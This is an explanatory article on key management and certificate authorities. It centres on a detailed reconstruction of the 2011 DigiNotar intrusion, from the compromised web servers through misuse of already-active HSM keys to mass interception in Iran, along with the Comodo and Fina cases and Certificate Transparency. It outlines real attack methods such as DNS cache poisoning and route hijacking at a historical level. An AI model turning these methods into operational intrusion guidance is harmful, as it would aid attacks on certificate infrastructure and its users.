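# Certificate authorities, key custodians and coercion: the human layer of encryption

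## What keys do, and who holds them

Encryption converts readable data into a form that only the holder of a key can turn back. The method of conversion, called the algorithm, is usually public, so secrecy depends on the key, a number too long to guess in practice. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, compares a key to the combination of a safe, because even the strongest safe gives no protection against someone who knows the combination. Encrypting a file therefore reduces the problem of protecting the file to the smaller one of protecting its key, which someone has to guard for as long as the file matters.

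### Public and private keys

Symmetric encryption, the older kind, uses the same key to lock and unlock messages, so two people must share a key before they can talk privately. A network of n people needs a key for every pair, or n(n − 1)/2 keys. Whitfield Diffie's *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (1988) puts that at about five thousand keys for a hundred people and half a million for a thousand. A central office could hand out keys on request, but Diffie distrusted the idea because an office that knows everyone's keys is open to "either burglary or subpoena".

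Public-key cryptography, which Diffie worked out with Martin Hellman at Stanford in the mid-1970s, gives each person a pair of keys. The owner publishes one, the public key, and keeps the other, the private key, secret. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key will open. The owner can also use the private key to compute a digital signature from a message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody without the private key could have produced it. A valid signature shows who signed the message and that no one has altered it since.

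Hellman also found a way for two strangers to agree on a secret over a line that others can hear. They publicly agree on a prime number q and a base a. Alice picks a secret number x and sends the remainder when a^x is divided by q. Bob picks a secret number y and sends the remainder for a^y. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and takes the remainder again, which gives them both the remainder for a^(xy). With q = 11, a = 2, x = 3 and y = 4, Alice sends 8, Bob sends 5, and both arrive at 4. An eavesdropper who sees the 8 and the 5 has to work backwards to an exponent, which is easy with numbers this small. Diffie estimated that with a prime of about 1,000 bits, Alice or Bob needed some 2,000 multiplications to compute the number to send, while working backwards was far beyond the computers of 1988. Modern systems use larger primes or a different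 kind of arithmetic, but the principle is the same.

### One connection to a bank

When a customer opens her bank's website, her browser and the bank's server use all of these tools in a protocol named Transport Layer Security (TLS). Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* sets out the steps. The browser sends a random number, a list of the encryption methods it supports and the public half of a key pair made for this one connection. The server replies with the public half of its own new key pair. Each side combines its own private half with the other's public half to produce a shared secret, derives session keys from it, and encrypts everything that follows.

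At this point the browser has a private connection but no evidence of who is at the other end. A thief running a fake wireless hotspot could have completed the same exchange. So the server next sends a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name, here the bank's domain. The server then signs the whole conversation so far with the matching private key, which shows that it holds that key. Each side finishes with a checksum computed from the new secret, which would expose any tampering with the earlier messages. The browser sends the customer's password only after these steps are complete.

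A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs certificates, and browsers and other software accept its signature. The bank makes its own key pair, sends the CA the public half and shows that it controls the domain. The CA never needs the bank's private key.

Browsers carry a short list of root keys rather than every key that signs websites' certificates. To check a website's certificate, a browser follows a chain of signatures until it reaches a root on its list. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, publishes its chains. In late 2026 one of the default chains had five links: the website's certificate, an intermediate named YE1, Root YE, ISRG Root X2 and ISRG Root X1, with each certificate signed by the key of the next. This chain is longer than most because Root YE dates only from September 2025 and few browsers include it yet, so the chain continues to older roots.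 Let's Encrypt keeps its root keys offline and does the daily signing with four intermediates, so the keys whose loss would do the most harm are seldom used.

No higher CA signs a root. The people who run a browser or operating-system maker's root programme put it on the list, and so decide which CAs the maker's software trusts. The TLS standard leaves the interpretation of certificates to the designers of the software that uses it. *New Lists of Mozilla Root CAs* (Wilson, 2025) listed 144 roots that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, accepted for websites. However carefully the bank chooses its CA, its customers' browsers would also accept a certificate for the bank's domain from any other CA they trust. For this reason *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the European Union cybersecurity agency ENISA on the break-in at the Dutch CA DigiNotar, described each CA as "a single point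 of failure".

### What a thief gains from each key

A stolen decryption key can expose data that was encrypted long before the theft. Suppose a thief copied a company's encrypted backups three years ago and obtains the key today. The thief can now read every file in them without accessing the company's systems again or leaving a trace there. Nobody can undo this, and a new key will protect only the backups the company makes from now on.

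A thief who steals a CA's signing key can sign a false certificate that attaches the bank's name to the thief's own key, and then pose as the bank. The stolen key decrypts nothing, because the CA used it only to sign. The thief must also get the customer's traffic before it reaches the bank. ENISA lists the usual means: a rogue hotspot, corrupted address records, malware on the victim's machine, or access at the internet provider. Diffie pointed out in 1988 that an intruder who corrupts a central office of symmetric keys can read whatever a passive wiretap has recorded, whereas one who steals a certificate-signing key must intercept each conversation live, decrypt it and re-encrypt it in both directions. He called the procedure "cumbersome at best" and noted that such active taps are in principle detectable. A browser maker can also stop the false certificates from working in its browser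 by removing the CA's root from its list.

The bank's own private key falls between these cases. Whoever steals it can impersonate that one bank. Whether the thief can also read last year's recorded traffic depends on forward secrecy, which means that the later theft of a long-term key does not expose earlier sessions. Older versions of TLS allowed a mode without forward secrecy, in which the browser encrypted a secret to the server's long-term key, so a thief with that key could decrypt every session recorded in that mode. TLS 1.3 removed it. The server now uses its long-term key only to sign, and the secrecy of each session depends on temporary keys that both sides generate and then discard.

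Diffie used spy cases to explain the value of forward secrecy. In the late 1970s Christopher Boyce, a code clerk at the contractor TRW, copied keying material due for destruction and sold it to the Russians. Jerry Whitworth did much the same at a US naval air station. At Whitworth's trial the judge asked why anyone would bother to destroy yesterday's keys. The expert witness replied, "A used key, Your Honor, is the most critical key there is." With forward secrecy, a used key would have been worth almost nothing to the buyers.

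According to Rescorla, the protection holds only if both sides erase the session keys and everything from which someone could rebuild them. A server that keeps them has in effect created more long-term keys to guard. Data that a browser sends early, to save time when it resumes a connection, does not get full forward secrecy. TLS also does not protect connections made after someone steals a signing key.

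### The people involved

Machines do nearly all of the daily work with keys, and Barker and Barker allow a device or an organisation to own one. But they require each such key to have a human "sponsor" who is responsible for managing it, and their guidance suggests four reasons why.

Somebody has to create the key and be able to vouch that no one copied it in the process. Somebody also has to be able to recover it, because a lost key means lost data. *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson's survey of fraud at cash machines in the early 1990s, points out that a bank's keys must be always available to its systems as well as secret, and every spare copy is another that could be stolen. Recovery also takes judgement, because users who have lost a key can't use it to prove who they are, and someone else must decide whether to believe them. Keys also need replacing. Under the rule in Mozilla's *CA/Root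 CA Lifecycles*, a root certificate is no longer trusted for websites once its key is more than 15 years old, so Let's Encrypt expects ISRG Root X1, which it generated in June 2015, to lose that trust in June 2030. When something goes wrong, an auditor or a court needs a person to hold accountable.

A key custodian is a person who holds a key, a share of a key, or the means to activate one. Several groups fit the description, or can expose a key without fitting it:

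- Operators at a CA. They normally work through a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs or decrypts on request without releasing them. Anderson called the version that banks used "basically a PC in a safe". An operator cannot easily copy the key out of it, but can ask it to sign the wrong thing.
- Cloud and company administrators, who decide which accounts may use a key. They may never see the key itself. An intruder with an administrator's login does not need to see it either.
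- Holders of key shares, where an organisation has split a key so that any k of n people can rebuild it and fewer than k learn nothing about it.
- Escrow agents. Key escrow is an arrangement in which a third party keeps a copy of a key, or a means of recovering it, for later access. Diffie told Communications of the ACM that he had never regarded a call as secure "if some third party knew the key", and an escrow agent is such a party by design.
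- Software publishers, who sign updates with a private key of their own. Devices install what carries that signature, including, if the publisher slips or turns, a program that reads the user's keys.
- Individual users, with their passcodes, recovery phrases and cryptocurrency wallets, and usually with no colleague to check what they do.

### Five ways custody fails

Custodians can lose control of keys in five ways. The first is intrusion through poor procedure, as at DigiNotar, where investigators found weak administrator passwords and too little logging, although auditors had inspected the company every year. The second is error, such as leaving a key in a file that anyone can download. The third is theft by insiders such as Boyce and Whitworth. The fourth is social engineering, in which an outsider gets access by deceiving or persuading a person, without breaking a technical control. The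 fifth is compulsion, by a court order or by violence. Violent theft of keys or cryptocurrency is called a wrench attack.

Real cases often combine error, deception and misuse of trusted access. Anderson described a bank that had bought a security module but had no terminal able to drive it, so a contractor lent a laptop. Internal auditors and senior managers took part in creating the key that the bank was to share with the card network VISA, and none of them realised that the laptop's software could record everything that passed through it. The contractor captured the key and later used it to decrypt the bank's PIN key, the secret from which the bank derived its customers' PINs. By his own account he did it for fun and took no money. The encryption worked as designed, but the officials had made an error and trusted a helper who deceived them.

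Anderson found that most of the frauds in his survey came from implementation mistakes and management failures, and few from codebreaking. His evidence is old and covers one industry, and he gathered it while advising customers who were suing their banks. But Adi Shamir, one of the three inventors of the RSA encryption system, reached a similar view. *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography* (Kabay, 2004) reports a lecture in which Shamir stated as a law that "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated" and said he knew of no major security failure that had come from heavy codebreaking.

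An attacker who wants the data will take the easiest route, whether that is a flaw in the mathematics, a flaw in the software, or a person with access to the key. For human attackers, the easiest route has often been the person. It is unclear whether this would also be true for an adversary with superhuman powers of persuasion, or one able to target thousands of custodians at once, because such an adversary might also be far better at finding flaws in software and mathematics.

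## How the DigiNotar intruder obtained valid certificates

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. By 2011 it sold certificates to websites, issued others for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and supplied part of the Dutch government's certificate system. That summer an intruder made its machines sign hundreds of false certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), written for Fox-IT, gives the fullest account. Fox-IT is a security company that investigated the intrusion first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch interior ministry.

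DigiNotar kept its CA servers and their HSM in a room that staff entered through interlocking doors, using an electronic card, a hand scan and a PIN. Two people had to approve each ordinary certificate request. The network had 24 segments, and a firewall separated the one with the CA servers from the offices and the internet. But the firewall's 156 rules included many exceptions, and administrators could operate every system from their own desks using remote desktop software.

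### From the web servers to the CA servers

Two of DigiNotar's public web servers ran DotNetNuke, a program for managing websites, in an outdated version with well-known security holes. The intruder broke into both servers on 17 June 2011 and installed scripts for uploading and downloading files. The intruder then used the servers as a relay between the internet and DigiNotar's internal network. Fox-IT later recovered the names of 125 files that had passed through them.

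Later that day the intruder reached a database server in the office network. A settings file on one of the web servers held a username and password for that database in plain text, and the firewall allowed the connection. The investigators concluded that the intruder had used a password found this way, but could not confirm that it came from that file. The intruder then used password-cracking tools, and one administrator's password was weak enough to guess by brute force. By 29 June the intruder had built tunnels for remote-desktop sessions through the port that normally carries encrypted web traffic, which the firewall let pass.

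Early on 1 July a workstation inside the CA segment began probing the machines around it. Fox-IT never examined that workstation, so nobody knows how the intruder got into the segment. By the following night the intruder had administrator rights on the CA servers. The locked room did not prevent this because the intruder was working by remote desktop. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), explains that all of these servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them.

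The intruder then needed more than a week to learn how to issue certificates. On 2 July the intruder's experiments crashed part of the CA software on one server, and another server logged the first attempts at signing. Over the next few days the intruder reissued old certificate requests outside office hours, wrote a script with long lists of new requests, and set up a process that sent files from a CA server to the relay several times a day.

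The intruder made the first rogue certificate at 13:05 on Sunday 10 July, for \*.google.com, a wildcard that covers mail.google.com and every other address of that form. By midnight the intruder had made 283 certificates. Another 124 followed on 18 July, and copies of those 124 on 20 July. Fox-IT could identify 531 in total, all from two of the eight CA servers, although the intruder had compromised all eight. The certificates carried 53 different names, including those of Yahoo, Facebook, Skype, the anonymity network Tor, the CIA and the British intelligence service MI6. The true number of certificates may be higher, because the investigators could identify a rogue certificate only by its conspicuous name.

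### The keys were already active

To issue a certificate, the intruder needed an active private key as well as control of a CA server. DigiNotar's private keys were stored in the HSM, which would sign only with a key that an employee had activated by inserting a smartcard and entering a PIN. Once a key was active, the CA software signed requests automatically. Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe the misuse of active keys and report no evidence that anyone copied a key out of the HSM. The intruder had no need to copy one, because the HSM signed whatever the compromised servers sent it.

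It therefore mattered which keys had been active between 1 and 20 July, but DigiNotar could not produce records of when its staff had used the smartcards. The company could account for only one card, which activated the keys for a set of CAs serving the payment company CCV. That card had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

Fox-IT found indirect evidence in the logs that private keys had been active on six of the eight servers. A CA regularly publishes a list of the certificates it has revoked and signs it with its private key. The software on those six servers had been producing these lists automatically, which it could do only with active keys. The CAs signing lists this way included all four that issued rogue certificates on the busier server, as well as DigiNotar's own root, whose key is the kind that Let's Encrypt keeps offline.

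Leaving a key active presumably saved employees from fetching a card whenever a list or certificate needed a signature, but it also removed the one step that someone working over the network could not perform. DigiNotar had an even stricter procedure for unusual certificates, in which an operator logged in with a smartcard, a colleague let the operator into the room, and another person verified the request. The intruder bypassed all these checks by sending requests straight to the software. Locking the cards away between uses would have reduced the opportunity but not eliminated it. The investigators note that an intruder who controlled a server could wait until staff next activated the key for a legitimate purpose.

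What happened at the module remains uncertain. The program files that the CA software used to communicate with it had unusual timestamps from the night of 2 July. The files matched the manufacturer's originals exactly, but the intruder could have replaced them with altered versions and later restored them. The module's logs might have resolved this, but DigiNotar had not followed the manufacturer's recommendation to store them on a separate server, and the module deleted its own copies whenever someone switched it off.

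### The certificate that DigiNotar missed

DigiNotar had an automated daily test that compared the certificates its servers issued with the records in its back office. The test had stopped working, and when staff restored it on 19 July, it flagged certificates with no matching record. The company revoked these and kept looking. By 27 July, according to Prins's figures, it had revoked 332. An outside security firm delivered its report that day, and on 28 July staff discovered that someone at an Iranian internet address had checked whether one of the rogue certificates was still valid. At the end of the month, DigiNotar believed it had contained the break-in.

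DigiNotar had missed a certificate for \*.google.com from the evening of 10 July. The intruder had manipulated the CA databases, and the certificate's serial number survived only in a deleted file that Fox-IT recovered later. When staff learned of the certificate from outside the company, they had to create a second one with the same serial number to revoke the first.

### How the interception worked

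Large-scale use of the certificate began on 4 August. Its holder still had to direct Gmail users to a false site, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the most likely method was poisoning the caches of name servers. A browser gets a website's numerical address from a name server, which stores recent answers in a cache. An attacker can flood the server with forged answers until it stores one. Everyone who looks up the site through that server then reaches the attacker's machine until the stored answer expires.

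The browser received the DigiNotar certificate at the false site and accepted it. Many browsers also sent the certificate's serial number to DigiNotar over the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check whether the company had revoked it. DigiNotar's server had no record of that number, but servers at the time normally answered "good" for unknown numbers. The attacker could then pass the traffic on to Google while reading it, or show a copy of the login page and collect passwords. With a stolen password or login cookie, the attacker could open the victim's stored mail and use the mailbox to reset passwords at Facebook, Twitter and other services.

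Fox-IT inferred DNS cache poisoning from the pattern of OCSP requests. About 6,000 of the affected addresses were outside Iran and belonged mainly to relays that carried people's traffic out of the country through encrypted tunnels. Interception equipment at an internet provider could not have diverted that traffic. A false entry placed directly in a central name server would have made requests grow steadily, but they rose and fell abruptly, as they would if poisoned entries kept expiring. Fox-IT cautioned that it could not be certain how users were diverted without detailed knowledge of Iran's networks.

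The OCSP logs also show the scale of the attack. Before DigiNotar revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August, its server answered "good" to 654,313 requests from 298,140 internet addresses. Iran accounted for 95% of the requests. (Fox-IT's summary applies that percentage to the addresses, but the detailed figures show that it refers to requests.) The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because a household or office can share one address, one person can use several, and old browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 sent no OCSP requests. The logs also contain a few hundred requests about eight other unknown serial numbers, which may have come from smaller attacks or the attacker's own tests.

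### How key pinning exposed the attack

On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum that Chrome had blocked the site with a certificate warning. Dark Reading's *Gmail Attack Highlights Web Insecurity* identifies him as "Alibo" and says he suspected his government or internet provider. It also reports that the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike examined the certificate and confirmed its signature was valid. The usual checks would therefore have accepted it.

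Chrome had made a further check, known as key pinning. A browser that pins a site's keys keeps a list of public keys for that site and rejects any certificate chain that contains none of them, even if every signature is valid. Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, had announced the feature in May in ImperialViolet's *Public key pinning* (2011). From version 13 of Chrome, a chain for most Google sites had to include a key belonging to Verisign, Google Internet Authority, Equifax or GeoTrust, and DigiNotar's chain did not. In *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, an email to a web security list, Palmer (2011) credited pinning with uncovering the affair. He added that users could not click past Chrome's warning, so an attacker with a false certificate could block Gmail but could not impersonate it.

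The pins gave only narrow protection. Google had built them into Chrome, and Langley (2011), in the same email discussion, believed that no other browser had them. He called built-in pinning "a crappy, dangerous solution" that was possible only because Google could update Chrome quickly if something went wrong. Many of the people under attack could not easily get Chrome, and Iranian readers who commented below Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) complained that US sanctions kept them from downloading it. The interception ran for more than three weeks before a Chrome user visited a pinned site, got the warning and reported it publicly. If the attacker had instead used one of the 19 rogue certificates for Yahoo's login page, Chrome's pins for Google sites would not have caught it.

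### Why the genuine certificates had to go too

Revoking the Google certificate did not make DigiNotar's other certificates safe. The CA servers stored their logs on their own disks, where an intruder with administrator rights could alter them, and Fox-IT found that someone had deleted records from the databases. On the server that issued the Dutch government's certificates, logging had stopped for eight hours on 2 July, presumably because the intruder switched it off. A server could therefore have issued rogue certificates even if its log showed none. The investigators also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate, two of them on the government server. Software errors could explain some of these, but nobody could rule out further rogue certificates.

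Certificates that DigiNotar had issued properly were also in doubt, because its software may have been able to copy them, keeping the name, serial number and dates but substituting the intruder's public key. A certificate dated long before the break-in could therefore be a forgery from July 2011. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the compromised servers, except those of CCV, whose smartcard had stayed in the vault. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the rule on its OCSP server so that it returned "revoked" for every serial number missing from the company's records.

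### Silence, takeover and bankruptcy

DigiNotar kept the July discoveries from its customers and the government. The Dutch government's computer emergency team heard of the Google certificate from its German counterpart and contacted the company on 29 August, nearly six weeks after DigiNotar's staff found the first rogue certificates. The mass interception began 16 days after that discovery, so a prompt warning would have given browser makers time to remove DigiNotar's root before most of the victims were exposed. ENISA also judged that immediate reporting would have limited the damage considerably, and cited a Dutch member of parliament who said the company had put lives at risk.

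According to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, which draws on press reports of the time, DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO, announced the breach on 30 August and said it expected little effect on the certificate business. DigiNotar also said that government websites were not at risk. But browser makers were already withdrawing their trust. Microsoft took DigiNotar's root off its list and Mozilla prepared new versions of Firefox, according to eSecurity Planet's *Fraudulent SSL Cert for Google Revoked*.

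On 2 September Fox-IT found that the intruder had also breached the server for government certificates. The next day the Dutch state publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and put its own director in charge of operations. The interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, warned that visitors to government websites could not be sure they had reached the right site, and the government advised citizens to go back to pen and paper. Prosecutors began looking into whether DigiNotar's slow disclosure was criminally negligent. On 14 September the telecommunications regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of legally binding signatures, and on 20 September a court declared the company bankrupt.

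Replacing the certificates took longer. DigiNotar's government certificates remained valid until 28 September, and most of the others until 1 November. The Dutch tax and customs administration kept some in use even after that, having added other security measures and accepted the remaining risk. Fox-IT had been unable to examine two of the machines because the administration could not do without them.

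### The Comodo breach of March 2011

Four months earlier, an attacker, possibly the same one, had obtained false certificates from Comodo, a much larger CA. Comodo let resellers approve certificate requests on its behalf. CRN's *Bogus Comodo SSL Certs Targeted Google, Yahoo In Attack Linked To Iran* reports that the attacker stole the username and password of one of these resellers in southern Europe, which DW's *Compromised connections* (2011) names as GlobalTrust in Italy. According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), the attacker used the account on the evening of 15 March to order nine certificates, including ones for Google, Yahoo, Skype and Mozilla's own site for browser extensions. Comodo (2011) stated that neither its CA infrastructure nor the keys in its HSMs had been compromised, so the attacker, as at DigiNotar, had obtained signatures without removing the keys from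 their modules.

Comodo responded to its breach better than DigiNotar did. An internal check caught the attack almost at once, while the attacker was still using a reseller's account, and the company revoked all nine certificates within hours. It told the public eight days later. Because the orders had come through that one account, Comodo could list what the attacker had obtained, which DigiNotar never could. When someone tried another reseller account on 26 March, new controls stopped the attempt. This is largely Comodo's own account. The company's size may also have helped it survive. ENISA put Comodo's market share at about a quarter and wrote that CAs of this size were arguably too large to fail, since removing Comodo's roots would have disrupted websites worldwide.

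The script on DigiNotar's server contained a Persian phrase, meaning roughly "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader", that had also appeared after the Comodo breach. An Iranian who said he was 21 claimed responsibility for both attacks. Someone using the name ComodoHacker supported the claim by signing a program with the rogue Google certificate, which required the matching private key. Fox-IT traced several of the intruder's connections to Iran, including one made when the intruder forgot to use a relay and corrected the mistake five seconds later. This evidence does not establish who ran the interception or whether a government ordered it.

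### Technical and organisational failures

Several of DigiNotar's failures were technical. Its web software was out of date, a password was stored in a readable file, and one login gave access to all the CA servers. The investigated servers had no antivirus software, which Prins notes would normally detect some of the intruder's tools. Two other weaknesses were outside the company. Browsers accepted a Google certificate from any trusted CA, and a protocol returned "good" for certificates nobody had on record.

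Organisational failures made these weaknesses worse. Staff left keys active and kept no record of the smartcards. The daily test that could have caught the first rogue certificates was not working until nine days after the intruder made them. DigiNotar could not give Fox-IT a complete list of its own equipment, and F-Secure, a Finnish security company, found pages on DigiNotar's website that hackers had defaced in 2009 and nobody had cleaned up. The most damaging failure was probably DigiNotar's decision in July to stay silent about the intrusion.

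Hoogstraaten and colleagues report no sign that anyone bribed, persuaded or threatened a DigiNotar employee. The steps that Fox-IT could reconstruct did not require inside help. Investigators can't rule out inside help with entering the CA segment, however, because nobody examined the workstation through which the intruder seems to have entered it.

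## How certificate authorities are checked today

In November 2011, two months after DigiNotar's bankruptcy, the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association of CAs and browser makers, adopted its first common rules for website certificates. Its rulebook, *Latest Baseline Requirements*, reached version 2.3.2 on 3 December 2026. The rules bind CAs only because browser makers enforce them by removing violators from their lists of roots.

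### From request to certificate

Suppose the bank needs a certificate for bank.example. A program on its server asks a CA for one, usually through a protocol named ACME, and the CA replies with a random token. The program must put the token where only the domain's owner should have control, either in a file at a fixed address on the website or in a record in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. The CA then looks for the token there. A token in the DNS can support a wildcard certificate, while a token in a file covers only that website.

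The CA also has to read the domain's CAA record, a DNS entry in which the owner can name the CAs allowed to issue certificates for it. A CA missing from that list must refuse. This check would not have stopped the DigiNotar intruder, because the CA performs it itself and someone who controls its signing software can skip it.

The token check relies on the CA's request reaching the real website. Networks learn where to send traffic from other networks' announcements, and an attacker can falsely announce the bank's addresses. The CA's request then goes to the attacker's machine, which returns the right token. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) cites two attacks, on the cryptocurrency services KLAYswap and Celer Bridge, in which attackers obtained false certificates this way.

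When an attacker announces exactly the same block of addresses as the owner, only part of the internet follows the false route, so a CA that repeats the check from distant places should get conflicting answers. Each CA has had to use at least three remote locations since 15 March 2026, according to *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC* (Bonjean, 2026). SwissSign, a Swiss CA, says the minimum will be five by December 2026 and that the locations must be at least 500 kilometres apart.

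Repeating the check from several locations does not help if the attacker has changed the bank's DNS records, because every location receives the same false answer. CAs must now also verify the signatures that some domains attach to their DNS records. Those signatures expose an answer forged on the way to the CA, but not a change made by someone who has logged in to the domain owner's account.

### The decisions left to people

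DigiNotar required two employees to approve each ordinary request, whereas ACME requires no approval from CA staff. The Forum has also retired most of the older ways of proving control of a domain, in which a CA wrote to, faxed, texted or telephoned a contact person. A ballot to phase out the rest took effect on 12 January 2026 (Zacharopoulos, 2026, *Results of Review Period*). CAs must stop relying on phone calls by 15 March 2027. They may keep using email to addresses such as admin@bank.example until 15 March 2028, although the rules already advise against it. An attacker could defeat these older methods by reading someone's mail or deceiving whoever answered the phone.

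Automation has moved this risk to the people who control domains. Someone who talks an employee of a bank's DNS provider into handing over the bank's account can pass every automated check. People also write and configure the CA's checking software, and some of them can bypass it for tests. Others decide when to revoke a certificate, which CAs browsers should trust, and whether an alert about an unfamiliar certificate deserves attention.

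### Certificate Transparency

In 2011 outsiders had no public record to check for DigiNotar's false certificates. Certificate Transparency (CT) is a set of public, append-only logs of issued certificates, where anyone can notice a false one. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) credits the DigiNotar breach with motivating CT. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, runs some of the logs.

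Before issuing a certificate, the CA usually sends a draft to several logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise signed with the log's private key to publish the entry within a set time, typically 24 hours. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate. Most modern browsers reject a certificate without timestamps from at least two logs. A timestamp covers the certificate's name, dates and public key, so nobody can transfer it to a copy with a different key, the kind of forgery that made DigiNotar's older certificates suspect.

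A log may hold many millions of entries, and outsiders need a quick way to check that it works as promised. Logs therefore arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, using a hash function that turns any data into a fixed-length number. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same number. The log hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one number remains. It signs and publishes that number, called the root hash, which is unrelated to a CA's root certificate.

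Real logs use a function named SHA-256, which produces numbers up to 78 digits long. The example here uses a simpler rule, which multiplies the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, adds the results, and keeps the last two digits. In this example, four certificates, A to D, have the hashes 12, 45, 80 and 31.

```
             52
          /      \
        51        57
       /  \      /  \
     12    45  80    31
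      A     B   C     D
```

A and B combine to 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, which leaves 51. C and D give 57 in the same way, and combining 51 with 57 gives the root hash, 52. To prove that it contains C, the log sends an inclusion proof of two numbers, 31 and 51. The checker hashes C to get 80, combines 80 with 31 to get 57, then combines 51 with 57 to get 52, which matches the published root hash. A false certificate with the hash 81 would give 60 and then 73, which does not match. The checker never needs to see A or B. Each doubling of the log adds one number to the proof, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30.

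A consistency proof shows that a log has added entries without altering old ones. Suppose the log adds E and F, whose hashes of 9 and 66 combine to 89. The new root hash combines 52 and 89, which gives 79. Someone who remembers the old root hash needs only the number 89 to confirm that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. If the log's operator had replaced C, the left half of the tree would no longer produce 52. A dishonest operator could use simple arithmetic to find a replacement that still produces the old root hash under this toy rule, but could not do so under SHA-256.

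These proofs work only if everyone sees the same root hash. A dishonest log could show one tree to its victims and another to everyone else until somebody compared the two. Browsers generally don't request an inclusion proof during a connection and instead rely on the log's signed promise. Because two logs are required, one dishonest log can't hide a certificate on its own, and browser makers can stop accepting timestamps from a log that misbehaves.

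Certificate Transparency (CT) detects false certificates but does not prevent them. A log does not check whether the certificate authority verified control of the domain, so it records false certificates along with genuine ones. Detection depends on monitors, which are programs that read every new entry and alert domain owners to certificates for their names. If an owner has no monitor, or nobody reads its alerts, a false certificate can go unnoticed in a public log until it expires.

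Much software outside browsers does not enforce CT. Cloudflare notes that most programs for encrypted DNS lookups accept certificates without timestamps, and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, does the same by default. An attacker who targets such software can leave the false certificate out of the logs.

### The Fina certificates

Fina, a Croatian financial agency that also runs a CA, issued twelve certificates for the address 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025 without Cloudflare's approval. Cloudflare uses that address for a DNS service that millions of devices rely on. Anyone with a matching private key and a way to divert traffic could have posed as the service and given its users false addresses for websites.

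Fina said its staff were testing the live issuing system and had entered the wrong address. Most of the other names in the certificates were for unregistered domains, so Fina cannot have checked control of those either. Fina told Cloudflare that the private keys had never left its systems and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

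All twelve certificates were in public logs, yet the first public report came on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued. By then Fina had revoked nine, some within minutes of issuing them. On 3 September, Zhang (2025) pointed out in *Incident Report*, a message to a Mozilla security list, that the other three were still valid, the oldest dating from May.

Cloudflare sells CT monitoring, but its system did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. It had not turned on alerts for all its own domains either, because the alerts were too numerous for staff to review. When two outsiders reported the certificates through its bug-reporting programme on 2 and 3 September, employees misjudged both reports. The company began to investigate only after a message to a public mailing list. Few domain owners have better tools or more reason to watch the logs, so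 a smaller organisation could easily miss a false certificate for as long.

Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky. Chrome, Firefox, Apple's software and Android did not trust Fina by default, so Fina did not have to log certificates to satisfy them. Microsoft's root programme did trust it. About nine hours after Cloudflare alerted Microsoft, the company reported that it was blocking the certificates.

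### Revocation

The Forum's rules require a CA to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in the most serious cases. Since 2013 they have also barred a CA's status server from answering "good" for a certificate that the CA never issued. Such answers had helped the DigiNotar attacker. But the browser still has to learn of the revocation. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) describes status checks as slow and unreliable, partly because one web page can require dozens of queries to outside servers. Browsers that made these checks usually accepted the certificate if no answer came, so an attacker who controlled the victim's connection could block the query.

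Browser makers can send out their own block lists instead. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes how Google blocked a CA's compromised keys, and every certificate signed with them, without users having to update or restart the browser. This is much faster than in 2011, when Mozilla had to prepare new versions of Firefox to remove DigiNotar. It still depends on someone discovering and reporting the problem.

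### Shorter lifetimes

A certificate with a short lifetime soon stops being valid even if no one revokes it. In 2011 the Forum allowed certificates to last up to 60 months. In April 2025 it voted to cut the maximum from 398 days to 47, in steps that *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) sets out. Twenty-five CAs voted in favour, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and five CAs abstained. The same ballot shortened how long a CA may rely on an earlier check of the domain. The last column of the table is the sum of the two limits, which is the longest that one check can support a valid certificate.

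| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime | Reuse of a domain check | Combined limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

Some CAs are ahead of the schedule. Let's Encrypt has long issued 90-day certificates. According to its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026), the default will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027, and customers may choose 45 or 6 days instead.

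From 2029, someone who steals the bank's private key will be able to use it with the current certificate for at most 47 days, compared with 398 under the old limit. This protects the bank only if it makes a new key pair each time it renews, because otherwise the stolen key will also work with the new certificate. Even then, a thief who still has access to the server can copy each new key. Shorter lifetimes for website certificates do even less about the theft of a CA's signing key, because the certificates for those keys last for years.

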